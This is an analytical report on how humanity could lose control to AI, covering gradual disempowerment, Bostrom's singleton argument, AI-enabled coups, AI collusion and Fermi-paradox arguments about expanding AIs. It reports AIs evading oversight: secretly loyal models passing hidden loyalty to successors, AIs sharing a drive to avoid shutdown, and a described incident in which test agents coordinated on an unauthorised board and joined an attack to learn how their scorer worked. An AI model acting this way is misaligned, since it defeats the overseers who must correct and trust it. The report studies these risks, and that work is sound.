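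Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people control 95% of spending and AIs 5%, and that human spending grows by 3% a year and AI spending by 30%. After twenty years people would be spending 80% more than before, but their share would have fallen to about 15%. This would be relative disempowerment, because people would be richer but have much less say in what the economy produced. Absolute disempowerment would be competitive exclusion through prices, in which AIs bid up the cost of land, energy and materials until people could no longer afford necessities.

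### Whether owners and voters could keep their claims

People might avoid displacement by owning the AIs. Shareholders would then receive the profits and decide how to spend them, even if nobody worked. Retired people already live on savings and pensions without competing for jobs, and they keep their votes. If only a few people owned the AIs, most people would depend on redistribution, but the human line would continue.

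Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership, redistribution or a basic income could keep people prosperous. They doubt that owners would stay in control, because AIs would make decisions too quickly and in too much detail for people to follow. States have also seized property before, and a state that didn't need its citizens would have less reason to respect their claims.

Norway is a partial counterexample. It was already a democracy when it discovered oil, and it has remained one. Established institutions can therefore survive a large income that doesn't come from taxing people's work. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, so its example doesn't show that institutions would survive if the state needed people for none of these roles.

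Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes the problem worse. These accounts show society sliding towards disaster with no serious opposition, although people organise, strike and change their minds about technologies. Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour of failure can ruin a sound bank, and fear of losing control to AI could likewise cause political upheaval long before AI could take it. He calls such an upheaval a social singularity.

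The charge is a little too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, and they explain why companies and governments might resist less as they gained from AI. Neither side can yet say which force would be stronger. Jedlička is probably right that the process would not be smooth, but an upheaval could also bring to power a government that wanted AI police. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of output and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AIs make. If these measures rose while people could still reverse particular decisions, that would be some evidence for the objection.

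### How far the comparison with Neanderthals goes

The Neanderthal case supports the claim that one lineage can replace another without intending to, and so slowly that no generation sees it happen. The model in which neither lineage has a competitive advantage may also be relevant, because companies can keep producing AIs from data centres much as bands kept arriving from Africa. Many attempts to replace people in a role could fail and a later one could still succeed. The replacement might be permanent if nobody still had the skills to take the role back.

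But people build AIs and still decide how many there will be, while Neanderthals had no such control over modern humans. AIs also do work for people, which would make a₂₁ negative in the competition equations. With K₂ at 900 and a₂₁ at −0.2, a thousand AIs would raise the number of people the territory could support to 1,100.

The sign could change later if AIs needed people's land and energy more than people needed AIs' help. AIs and people have different needs, which ought to make coexistence easier, but a small overlap does not guarantee it if one population can become very large. If the territory could support 100,000 AIs, and each took 1% as much from people as another person does, a₂₁K₁ would be 1,000. This is more than the human carrying capacity of 900, so people would die out. Laws that reserved land and energy for people could prevent this, as long as somebody kept enforcing them.

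Neanderthals who joined modern human families left descendants. People could not interbreed with machines, and the closest they could come would be to merge with them, upload their minds or pass on their culture.

Chance is much less of a threat to eight billion people than it was to the Neanderthals, whose population is estimated at between 5,000 and 70,000. It would matter again if an AI kept only ten thousand people in a reserve, a number within that range. They could die out through bad luck and low birth rates even if the AI never harmed them, unless it cared enough to step in.

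## Whether one dominant power is safer for humans than many

Competition can displace people even if nobody attacks them. A power strong enough to end the competition might protect them, but it would have no rival to restrain it. Nick Bostrom has argued for such a power, which he calls a singleton, on two grounds. Most objections concern what would happen if it turned out badly.

### What competition could remove

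Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) argues that competition could strip away everything people value while civilisation went on growing:

1. Much of what makes life worthwhile, such as art, play, love and conversation, uses up time and resources.
2. Future minds might do without it. A mind that ran as software could copy itself and replace parts of its own thinking with more efficient programs, perhaps until nothing in it was conscious.
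3. Where such minds compete freely, those that put everything into working and copying themselves will make up a growing share of the population.
4. Competition could therefore end in a hugely productive civilisation with nobody in it who enjoys anything.
5. Rules that favour less efficient minds work only if they apply everywhere, because anyone outside them would outgrow everyone inside.

Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could keep this kind of evolution under control. If 99% of the world economy adopted protective rules and grew at 2% a year, while the other 1% refused and grew at 3%, the economy without the rules would become the larger one after about 470 years. The majority could use force long before then, but a majority that could reliably stop anyone from abandoning the rules would already be a singleton.

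The second premise is open to doubt, because enjoyment and friendship may help people to work well. Bostrom answers that these traits were useful in the human past but might not stay useful. For example, people use humour and art partly to show off qualities that are hard to fake, and future minds might prove the same qualities with a test result. The fourth step also depends on the efficient minds taking over what others own. If property were secure, a community of artists could keep its land and energy for as long as it liked, although its share of the economy would shrink towards zero.

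### Technologies that might need worldwide control

In the other argument, Bostrom (*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, 2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

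His main example is a hypothetical nuclear bomb that is easy to build. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough, any capable science student could have destroyed a city. Physicists had no way of knowing in advance that a bomb would require more than that.

The first premise is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely under the present world order. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Huemer (2020) supports the premise by arguing that almost every advance makes technology more powerful and efficient while leaving it open to misuse, and that if this continues long enough,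 one person will be able to destroy everything cheaply. However, defences improve too. Eighty years after the first atomic bomb, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no private group is known to have had one.

The second premise describes the present order, which Bostrom calls semi-anarchic. States cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a terrible crime. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. Human motives also vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

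The third premise is that milder remedies don't always work. Secrecy fails once somebody else makes the same discovery. Restricting materials fails if they are already everywhere, as glass and batteries are. The threat of punishment doesn't deter people who don't care what happens to them. Bostrom concludes that general protection requires extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them.

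The police would have to stop almost everyone who tried to use such a weapon. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use one whatever the penalty, which is at least 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them could destroy only a city, stopping 99.9% of them would still leave eight cities destroyed. If each could destroy the world, the police would need about a 99.9999% chance of stopping each one to keep the total risk below 1%.

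Bostrom imagines everybody wearing a collar of cameras and microphones, with AI watching the recordings and alerting human officers. At $140 a person each year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. He thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, or 800,000 innocent people if there were 8,000 plotters.

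Domestic surveillance would not help if the danger came from governments themselves, for instance if a new weapon gave an overwhelming advantage to whoever struck first. One country that refused to monitor its own biologists could also endanger all the others. Bostrom therefore wants an institution that can compel states to cooperate in such cases. By this argument, a single superpower able to impose emergency measures on everyone else would be enough.

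The argument is conditional, and Bostrom treats the first premise as an open question. He also does not say whether the surveillance and world governance would be worth having overall. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

### How a bad singleton could last

People who dislike their national government can sometimes move abroad. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* points out that under a world government they would have nowhere to go. Bostrom accepts a version of this worry, that a world government could be a single point of failure. If a sufficiently harmful ideology or interest group captured it, the new rulers might never permit the experiments that would show people a better way to live.

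The economist Bryan Caplan develops this objection in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Totalitarian governments, which try to control nearly every part of life, have not lasted long. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, while the Soviet Union and China became less repressive after less committed leaders succeeded Stalin and Mao. To last, such a regime would have to choose its future leaders carefully and protect them from doubt. According to a draft that Econlib (2005) quotes, it can't fully do this while free countries exist, because cutting future leaders off from outside influences would leave it dangerously far behind its rivals. A world government would not face foreign armies or competition from rivals.

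Caplan guesses there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand (reprinted in Econlib, 2008). In the chapter, he lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25% if only one country is left. These are one person's guesses, but the gap between the last two shows how much he thinks other countries protect against totalitarianism.

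A government with a 1% chance of falling each year would have about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting that long, the yearly risk would have to be below 0.07%. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* stresses the obstacles a regime would face. It would first have to dominate much of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change.

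A singleton also changes when the danger comes. Suppose a world of rival powers has a 0.1% chance of destroying itself each year, while a singleton has a 20% chance of being a permanent tyranny from the start and poses no other risk. The rival powers are safer over the first century, with a total risk of about 10%, but their risk passes 20% after about 220 years and reaches 63% after a thousand.

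These figures are invented, and they treat tyranny and destruction as equally bad, although Caplan suggests that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. They still show why people who agree about the dangers can disagree about the remedy. Anyone who expects rival powers to become less dangerous to one another, perhaps because inspections improve, has much less reason to accept the risk of a singleton now.

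### Coups that need few supporters

AI could remove the obstacle that Caplan thought most important, because a ruler would no longer need human heirs who shared the same beliefs. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that whoever took over a country might stay in power indefinitely by using AIs to preserve and pursue their goals. If those AIs kept enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death, no living person would be directing civilisation. The human line would then have ended in disempowerment, even though a human had chosen the goals.

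Even a dictator today depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who sometimes refuse to obey. Davidson and colleagues describe how AI could free a small group from this dependence, for example by replacing people with AIs openly loyal to a leader. In one of their scenarios, a government facing a foreign threat buys military robots in a hurry. The head of state insists that they obey his orders, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the president without settling which takes priority. In some situations the robots would therefore carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused.

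The loyalty could also be secret. Suppose AIs do nearly all the research at an AI company, and its chief executive tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation does the same to the one after it, and eventually the army buys a system descended from these models. Researchers have already trained models to hide their intentions, though Davidson and colleagues describe this deception as basic and easy to discover. Secret loyalty could become much harder to detect if the company's AIs were far better than the auditors', or if the auditors couldn't examine the training data.

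A small group could also keep the best AI to itself and use it to plan, hack or design weapons. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 a leading company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of an AI that was as efficient as the human brain. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000. Even the low figure would give one executive a staff as large as a large government's, without human employees who might talk to journalists.

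The group wouldn't have to defeat the whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. If the country were also far ahead of all others in AI, the coup's leaders might go on to dominate the world.

All of this requires AI well beyond what existed when Davidson and colleagues wrote, and the first two routes require governments and armies to rely on it heavily. Davidson and colleagues think precautions could make the risk very low. A leader who wanted power could cancel some of these precautions, but not all. For example, a president acting alone could not remove restrictions that a supplier had built into its AI. A president might also never attempt a coup without an obvious opportunity.

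Controlling the AIs doesn't remove the danger, since a coup leader would want obedient AIs. Disobedient ones might help with the coup and then take power themselves. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, an online forum post, argues that the two dangers are linked, because a person using AIs to seize a country would have few people available to keep them under control and so would have to trust them.

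### Whether many AIs would check one another

If one dominant power is dangerous, many AIs with different owners might be safer. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that developers can provide broad abilities by combining many specialised AI services, rather than by building a few general agents with their own long-term goals. He says customers mostly want particular services, such as translation or chip design. Each system would have a limited task and limited time and computing power.

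Drexler thinks such systems would be hard to unite against people because they would have different training, information and tasks, and most would have no plans beyond the current job. A conspiracy would also have to include nearly every system that could expose it. People could make conspiring harder still by giving several systems the same problem, keeping them apart and rewarding any that found a fault in another's work.

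The safety gained from having many AI systems depends on their being independent. Suppose ten AIs review a dangerous plan and each has a 70% chance of helping to conceal the danger. If the chances are independent, all ten will conceal it less than 3% of the time. If all ten have inherited the same flaw from the same training data, they will all conceal it 70% of the time.

AIs might also have more in common with one another than with people. Developers train them on much the same text by similar methods, and people can switch any of them off. Wu notes that development may reinforce the goal of avoiding shutdown in AIs from different projects, and takes this as a reason to expect evenly matched rivals. But that shared goal would also give those rivals a common interest against the people who can shut them down.

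Wu still expects people to be safer among several competing AIs than under one. Other AIs might resist one that wanted to exterminate humanity if they thought human extinction would help it more than them. States have sometimes protected a weaker country for this reason. In 1839 the great powers of Europe guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, partly because none of them wanted a rival to control it. Germany invaded anyway in 1914, and Belgium recovered its independence because Germany lost the war. Poland's neighbours, however, agreed to divide it among themselves. Rivalry among AIs would therefore protect people only if the AIs could not agree on how to share what people owned.

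There is some evidence that AIs can work together even when their developer means to keep them apart. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). In August, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to METR, the main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scorer worked.

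If METR is right, AIs can cooperate in large numbers without permission, which is a serious problem for any plan that relies on keeping them separate. But its findings are weak evidence about rival systems. The agents all came from one developer, which was testing them together, so they probably had little to gain by stopping one another. AIs from competing companies might have conflicting tasks, and their owners could reward them for reporting misconduct.

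METR's findings are a better reason not to rely on an AI to monitor other AIs from the same developer, because a monitor has to report an attack, not just stay out of it. A better test of Drexler's idea would bring together agents from several developers and let them gain either by colluding or by exposing collusion.

### Coalitions, shared control and limits on power

Some people hope for a dominant coalition instead of a dominant state. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Dario Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies use their lead in AI to keep the upper hand. Members could restrain one another, at least while none was strong enough to do without the rest. Countries outside the coalition would have no more protection than under a single dominant state. According to the paper, a state that won an AI race might not remain stable at home. A coalition of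 democracies could therefore come to include a dictatorship.

Shared control is meant to put checks inside the dominant power. Bostrom suggests designing surveillance so that it works only if several independent parties agree, and so that each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision. Suppose any five of seven keyholders can authorise its use. If each has an independent 20% chance of being corrupt, the chance that five or more are corrupt is about 0.5%. If each also has an independent 20% chance of wrongly refusing in an emergency, fewer than five will approve about 15% of the time. A single keyholder with the same faults would carry a 20% risk of each failure, but the group would lose its advantage if one president appointed all seven or if they all relied on the same AI for advice.

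Davidson and colleagues want to limit what any one person can control. They recommend that:

- no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup;
- armed forces should buy their AI from several suppliers;
- developers should share their most capable systems with several independent groups;
- governments should avoid putting all advanced AI development into one project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

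The last exception could be very large. A single project would make it easier to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, the kind of protection Bostrom argues for, but it would also give its leaders the exclusive access that makes a coup easier. Having several suppliers would not help much if they had all built their products on the same secretly loyal model.

Limits also need somebody to enforce them, especially if leads in AI tend to grow. An enforcer strong enough to hold back the largest powers would be close to a singleton, though it might control only a few technologies. Bostrom's argument about dangerous inventions requires only this limited kind of enforcer. Some technologies would need more intrusive enforcement than others. A limit on very large data centres might require inspectors to watch a few hundred buildings, whereas preventing anyone from making a plague at home might require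 them to watch everybody.

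## The first civilisation to expand through space

On Earth, a power that wanted to dominate would have to defeat or outgrow existing rivals. A civilisation spreading through space might meet nobody, and could take whole galaxies by getting there first. Whether this has happened anywhere is part of the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950, "Where are they?" *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) puts the number of stars in the Milky Way at about 250 billion. If one in a billion had produced a technological civilisation, there would be about 250 of them, most of them probably much older than ours. Yet astronomers have found no signals, no engineering around other stars and no alien machines in the solar system.

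### Tipler's probes and the reply from Sagan and Newman

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler sharpened the paradox by considering machines instead of living travellers. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the materials it finds, so a civilisation would need to launch only one. If the number of probes doubled with each round of copying, 38 doublings would produce more probes than the galaxy has stars. At 500 years per copy, the time needed by a design from the same year, the copying would take 19,000 years. Flight would take much longer, but a probe moving at a hundredth of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years, a thousandth of the galaxy's age. No such probe seems to be here, so Tipler concluded that intelligent aliens do not exist.

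The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman replied in 1983. Kipping (2026) recounts several of their suggestions in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*. Aliens might have avoided the solar system because intelligence was evolving here. Some might have built machines to hunt down self-copying probes. Expansion might also be uneven, leaving large gaps. Sagan and Newman thought an intelligent species would see the danger of uncontrolled copying and refrain from it.

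Restraint explains the silence only if nearly every civilisation practises it, and species that evolved separately have no obvious reason to agree. Hunting by predator probes does not seem to explain it very well either, since Kipping cites simulations in which they made little difference to the number of ordinary probes. Gaps in settlement are a more plausible explanation, because expansion can leave whole regions empty if settlements often found no others. But this works better for settlers who need pleasant planets than for machines that can operate on asteroids.

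### Berezin's "first in, last out"

Berezin (2018), in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, sides with Tipler and adds an account of what the first expander does to everyone else. His argument has four premises:

1. Any life that matters to the paradox grows.
2. Filling a galaxy takes very little time compared with evolving intelligence.
3. The first life to travel between the stars destroys its competitors, probably without noticing them.
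4. Nobody has destroyed us, so we are the first.

Berezin's definition focuses on growth and reproduction and leaves out intelligence, so that it can cover organisms, rebellious AIs and planet-sized minds. He accepts that a civilisation that stopped growing would still be alive, but it would be invisible from a distance and so irrelevant to the paradox. This is a reasonable way to decide what astronomers might see, but it does not show that any particular civilisation, such as ours, will keep growing.

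The premise about time is much stronger, at least within one galaxy. Berezin gives 100,000 years as the minimum for filling the galaxy and compares this with the 3.5 billion years that intelligence took to evolve on Earth. If two civilisations each arise at a random time in a five-billion-year period, the chance that they arise within a million years of each other is about 1 in 2,500. If either could fill the galaxy in a million years, the earlier one would almost always do so before the later one arose.

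Over larger distances, the first civilisation has less of an advantage. Berezin gives a minimum of 500 million years for expansion through the supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. With the same random starting times, there is a 19% chance that the second civilisation appears before the first has finished expanding. Such an overlap is even more likely if there are more than two civilisations.

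Berezin explains the destruction by comparing the expander to a construction crew that flattens an anthill because it has no reason to protect it. But ants are common, and living planets might be extremely rare, even across a million galaxies. NASA is already planning a telescope to look for oxygen and methane around other stars, so an expander would probably notice life before arriving. It might not care, but it could protect an inhabited system with very little effort by programming its probes to pass it by.

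Berezin expects probes to be careless even if their makers were careful. Copying errors could be one cause. A probe that lost the instruction to avoid living planets would have more material to use, so its descendants could slowly become more common. This gives some support to his premise, but not to his use of "necessarily".

An expanding civilisation would mostly prevent rivals from evolving rather than displace existing ones. Intelligence appeared only at the very end of the 3.5 billion years of life on Earth, so an expander that reached a planet at a random moment would usually find microbes or no life at all.

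### From "can" to "will"

Berezin argues that one rogue AI could fill the supercluster with copies of itself, and that there is no use asking why it would: "All that matters is that it can." He compares the situation to a shared pasture that a single greedy user can ruin.

With enough civilisations, this is nearly right. If each has a 1% chance of producing an unrestrained expander, the chance that at least one in a thousand civilisations will do so is over 99.99%. However, Berezin concludes that we are the first. In that case, only our behaviour has mattered so far, and our chance of producing such an expander is still 1%.

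He could reply that one civilisation contains many states, companies and AIs, any of which might launch a probe over the next million years. That depends on whether anyone can stop them. A singleton on Earth might be able to while every launch site is in the solar system. Once there are colonies ten light years away, a report of disobedience takes ten years to reach Earth, and the order to stop takes another ten to get back.

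A single bad actor would not always succeed. If a cautious civilisation had already put machines around every nearby star, a greedy latecomer would find the resources occupied and perhaps defended. The bad actor would have to be early or unusually strong, so the period before the first launches is especially important.

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, and three colleagues give a better reason to expect expansion than Berezin's "can". They argue that species, cultures and organisations on Earth have tended to move into new territory whenever they could, and that those that did left more successors, whatever their members wanted (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, 2021). A reader commenting on Craig Walton's essay *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* objects that organisms move to places much like the ones they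 came from, and that space is nothing like those places. This is a good objection to expansion by people, but a weaker one to expansion by machines, which already work throughout the solar system.

The first expander from Earth might well be a machine. By Berezin's definition, an AI that had rebelled against its makers would count as life like any other. If it replaced humanity and then filled the galaxy, humans would have lost the contest even though the winner came from Earth. He also thinks forces like free-market capitalism can push a society in a direction no individual wants, so the AI would not need to rebel. People could lose their influence gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, and the economy they left behind could carry on expanding.

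### What expansion would cost

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that expanding through space could take very few resources. This matters because one bad actor could not manage it if it took the effort of a whole civilisation for thousands of years. They assume that humans will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and to automate any task they can perform. An acorn weighing a gram can already build an oak tree, which then makes more acorns. They therefore settle on a self-copying machine of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms.

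Most of a probe's launch mass would be fuel for stopping, because the launcher could stay at home but the brakes have to travel. For a probe that slows down by rocket, the relativistic rocket equation is

Δv = c tanh((w/c) ln(m₀/m₁))

where Δv is the speed it must lose, c is the speed of light, w is the effective exhaust speed, m₀ is the mass before braking and m₁ the mass afterwards. With a fission rocket, w is about 4% of the speed of light. Stopping from half the speed of light then takes a million times the final mass, so 30 grams becomes about 31 tonnes. Rounding up, Armstrong and Sandberg consider three probes:

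| Braking rocket | Cruising speed | Launch mass |
|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes |
| Fusion | 80% of light speed | 15 tonnes |
| Antimatter | 99% of light speed | 5 kg |

Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that about six hours of the Sun's energy would be enough to start colonising the entire reachable universe. The Sun's output is roughly twenty trillion times what humanity uses today, so only a civilisation that has already surrounded the Sun with collectors could easily spare this much. A faction with 1% of that civilisation's energy could collect the same amount in 25 days, so Berezin's single bad actor looks quite capable of acting alone.

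The estimate depends heavily on the mass of the machine. Armstrong and Sandberg give 500 tonnes as a conservative upper limit. If the energy required rose in proportion to the mass, six hours would become more than 11,000 years. That is still short by astronomical standards, but long enough for a government to notice.

Probes that take few resources to build also make a head start less secure. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. A fusion probe travelling at 80% of the speed of light would reach it in about 3.1 million years, and an antimatter probe at 99% in about 2.5 million. A rival that launched an antimatter probe half a million years after the fusion probe would still arrive first. Expanding first therefore guarantees a civilisation a region only if nobody nearby finds a much faster way to travel.

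Aliens from millions of other galaxies could have reached the Milky Way by now using the same methods. This makes it harder to explain why we see no sign of aliens by supposing that none arose in our own galaxy.

### Whether our existence shows that we are first

Kipping calculates how few waves of expansion would fill the universe. He assumes that each galaxy has a small, constant chance of launching a wave, that every wave moves at the same speed, and that none launches before a certain date. In his model, regions that a wave has reached no longer produce observers like us.

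The mathematics is simplest if space itself is not expanding. A wave that began s years ago at speed u has covered a sphere of volume (4/3)π(us)³. Adding up all the launches since the starting date gives the average number of waves that have reached any particular galaxy:

X = (π/3) n λ u³ T⁴

Here n is the number of galaxies per unit of volume, λ is the launch rate per galaxy and T is the time since launches began. The fraction of galaxies that no wave has reached is e^(−X). Kipping's full version allows for the expansion of space, and gives these conditions for half the universe to be full today:

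| Earliest launches | Speed of the wave | Launches needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang | 10% of light speed | 1 per 240,000 galaxies |
| 4.5 billion years after | 10% of light speed | 1 per million galaxies |
| 4.5 billion years after | nearly light speed | 1 per billion galaxies |

Ten times as many launches would fill 99.9% of the universe. The universe therefore goes from nearly empty to nearly full over a fairly narrow range of launch rates.

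These results weaken Berezin's last step. If expanding civilisations filled 99.9% of the universe, anyone like us would live in the remaining 0.1%, because nobody like us could live anywhere else. Their surroundings would look as empty as they would in a universe with no expanders. Our survival shows that no destructive wave has reached us, but such waves may have started long ago and be on their way. It also does not show that we would destroy anybody, since a peaceful species that was alone would also see no one else.

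Kipping also tries a bolder form of anthropic reasoning, the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to theories that predict more observers like us. At a higher launch rate, more civilisations arise but less room remains for them. If X = kλ, where k collects everything else in the formula, the number of observers is proportional to λe^(−kλ). This is greatest when kλ = 1, which makes the universe about 63% full, and we would then be neither alone nor first. Kipping acknowledges that philosophers disagree about whether to accept the assumption, so his result gives a reason to doubt Berezin's conclusion but does not measure how full the universe is.

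### The loud-aliens model

Hanson and colleagues try to estimate how full of aliens the universe is from what astronomers and geologists know. They call aliens loud, or "grabby", if they expand quickly, last a long time and visibly change the regions they control, and quiet otherwise. No loud civilisation can arise inside another's region, and each one expands until it meets a neighbour.

About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last roughly two thousand times as long. If life can evolve around those stars, most civilisations ought to appear far in the future, so humans seem to have arrived very early. Loud aliens would explain this by imposing a deadline. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilisation can evolve in an empty region, so any that sees an empty sky must have appeared before then.

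One of the model's three parameters describes how quickly the chance of producing a civilisation rises with time. If evolution has to get through n hard steps, each of which would usually take much longer than the planet lasts, the chance of completing them all within time T is proportional to T^n. With six steps, a planet that lasts twice as long has 64 times the chance of completing them.

Hanson and colleagues estimate n from the history of the Earth, because hard steps that all happen to finish in time tend to be spread evenly over the period available. That period is about 5.4 billion years. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, and complex life can survive for about another 1.1 billion. If e steps have happened on Earth, the gaps at the start and end should each average 5.4/(e + 1) billion years. The longer gap gives about 4 steps and the shorter one about 12. They use 6 as their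 middle estimate and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.

Another parameter sets how often loud civilisations appear. Hanson and colleagues estimate it by treating today's date as a typical one for a loud civilisation to begin, because humans have some chance of starting one within ten million years. The method works even if humans never start one. They compare it to estimating a planet's gravity from how high you think you could jump, which you can do without jumping.

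The remaining parameter is the speed of expansion, which they infer from the fact that we see no loud aliens. If a civilisation began expanding a billion light years away at half the speed of light, its light would arrive after a billion years and its frontier after two billion, ignoring the expansion of space. For the billion years in between, anyone here would see its region growing in the sky, usually to a size much larger than the full moon. At 90% of the speed of light, that period would be only about 110 million years. Since we see no such region, the aliens probably expand at more than half the speed of light.

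By these estimates, loud civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and ours could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each loud civilisation would eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, with the earliest usually holding the most.

In Hanson and colleagues' model, unlike Berezin's, early arrival determines who holds which region, and no civilisation takes everything. One civilisation may control all the resources in its region, leaving any species that would have evolved there later no chance to compete for them. Hanson and colleagues leave open whether neighbouring civilisations would fight or keep a peaceful border when they met. They also allow that a loud civilisation might let others arise within its region, so the model does not depend on extermination.

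Quiet aliens would have to be very common for astronomers to find any. Hanson and colleagues calculate that, with n at 6, there would have to be over 10,000 quiet civilisations for every loud one before we could expect even one quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy. For us to expect one to be active there now, the ratio would have to exceed ten million, assuming that each lasts a million years. Ratios that high would be bad news for us, because they would mean that civilisations like ours almost never spread.

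The most serious criticism is about the hard steps. Kipping reports that a 2025 paper by Mills and others forcefully challenges this account of evolution. Without hard steps, humans would seem much less early and the model would lose one of its three estimates. Kipping's own calculation shows that expanders could fill the universe without any hard steps, but not whether they have. Humans also seem less early if planets around small, long-lived stars are uninhabitable. With six hard steps and no planet lasting more than 10 billion years, humans would be among roughly the first tenth of civilisations, which is early but not very surprising.

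The estimate of the birth rate depends on a single date, from a species that has not become loud and may never do so. The estimate of speed assumes that loud aliens are easy to see. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, thinks advanced civilisations would spread through small, low-power machines that are hard to detect from other stars. Hanson and colleagues accept that if loud aliens left only subtle signs, the empty sky could not be used to estimate how fast they expand. Astronomers might then look for faint circular borders between their regions.

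*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) objects that a mostly full universe with an empty neighbourhood is hard to reconcile with the cosmological principle, the assumption that the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales. This objection seems weaker. The model gives every region the same chance of producing loud aliens, and ours looks empty because we could not have evolved in a full one.

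### AI as an explanation of the silence

Some writers think we have found no signs of other civilisations because AI destroys them before they can spread. Garrett (2024) argues in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare in the universe?* that AI develops much faster than space travel. A species therefore faces superintelligence while it still lives on one planet, where a single disaster can kill everybody. He suggests a typical technological civilisation lasts only 100 to 200 years.

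He puts this lifetime into the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R is the rate at which stars form, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of suitable planets around each of those stars. The next three terms are the fractions of suitable planets that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology. L is how many years a civilisation stays detectable. Garrett gives the product of the first three terms as about 0.1 and, optimistically, uses 0.1 for the product of the next three. This makes N about 0.01 × L, so if civilisations stay detectable for 100 to 200 years, the galaxy has one or two detectable civilisations at any time.

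The short lives of civilisations explain why we hear no radio signals, but not why none has spread through the galaxy. At Garrett's rate of one new civilisation in the galaxy every hundred years, ten million would have arisen in the last billion years. Even if AI had stopped 99.999% of them from expanding, a hundred would still have expanded, and by Tipler's reasoning one would be enough to colonise the galaxy.

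An AI that killed its makers could itself expand through space. Garrett grants that it would be better suited to space than they were, so we should see AIs instead of aliens. Walton, an Earth scientist, raises this objection to a 2024 article by Martin Rees and Mario Livio, who suggested that AIs might not expand because natural selection would not shape them. He thinks selection would act on any machines that copied themselves with small errors. He also finds it odd that an AI aggressive enough to exterminate its creators would always stay at home.

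Garrett's proposal works only if the AIs die too. He does mention wars that destroy both the AIs and their makers, such as a nuclear war that automated weapons escalate, and an early AI that still needed power stations and human technicians would not outlive one. But to explain the silence, this would have to happen nearly every time. The silence is, if anything, slight evidence that AI takeovers that leave a capable winner have not happened often nearby.

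*The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination*, an online essay, draws the opposite conclusion, that powerful AIs survive and forbid expansion. It argues that any civilisation would develop AGI before spreading through space, because large-scale space industry would require enormous computing power. Biological species would be unlikely to restrain themselves for long, so unless we are the first, something must hold nearly all civilisations back. The essay proposes that this is an AI strong enough to overrule its makers. The AI might exterminate them and then stay small, or persuade them all to stay small forever, but the essay considers coercion the most likely method. If the argument is right, the absence of visible alien expansion is evidence against the hope that AI will help humanity flourish without dominating it.

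In this report's terms, that would be permanent disempowerment. The human line would end under an AI that had taken control of everything on Earth but had no goals beyond it.

A commenter on the essay objects that we see no large AI civilisations either, so rule by AIs over their makers would not by itself explain anything. The author answers that one dominant AI could hold to a policy more consistently than a whole species. That may be true of each AI, but they would all have to choose the same policy. An AI that forbade expansion at home also couldn't stop another AI a thousand light years away unless it spread through the galaxy to enforce the ban. Its machines would then probably be in the solar system already.

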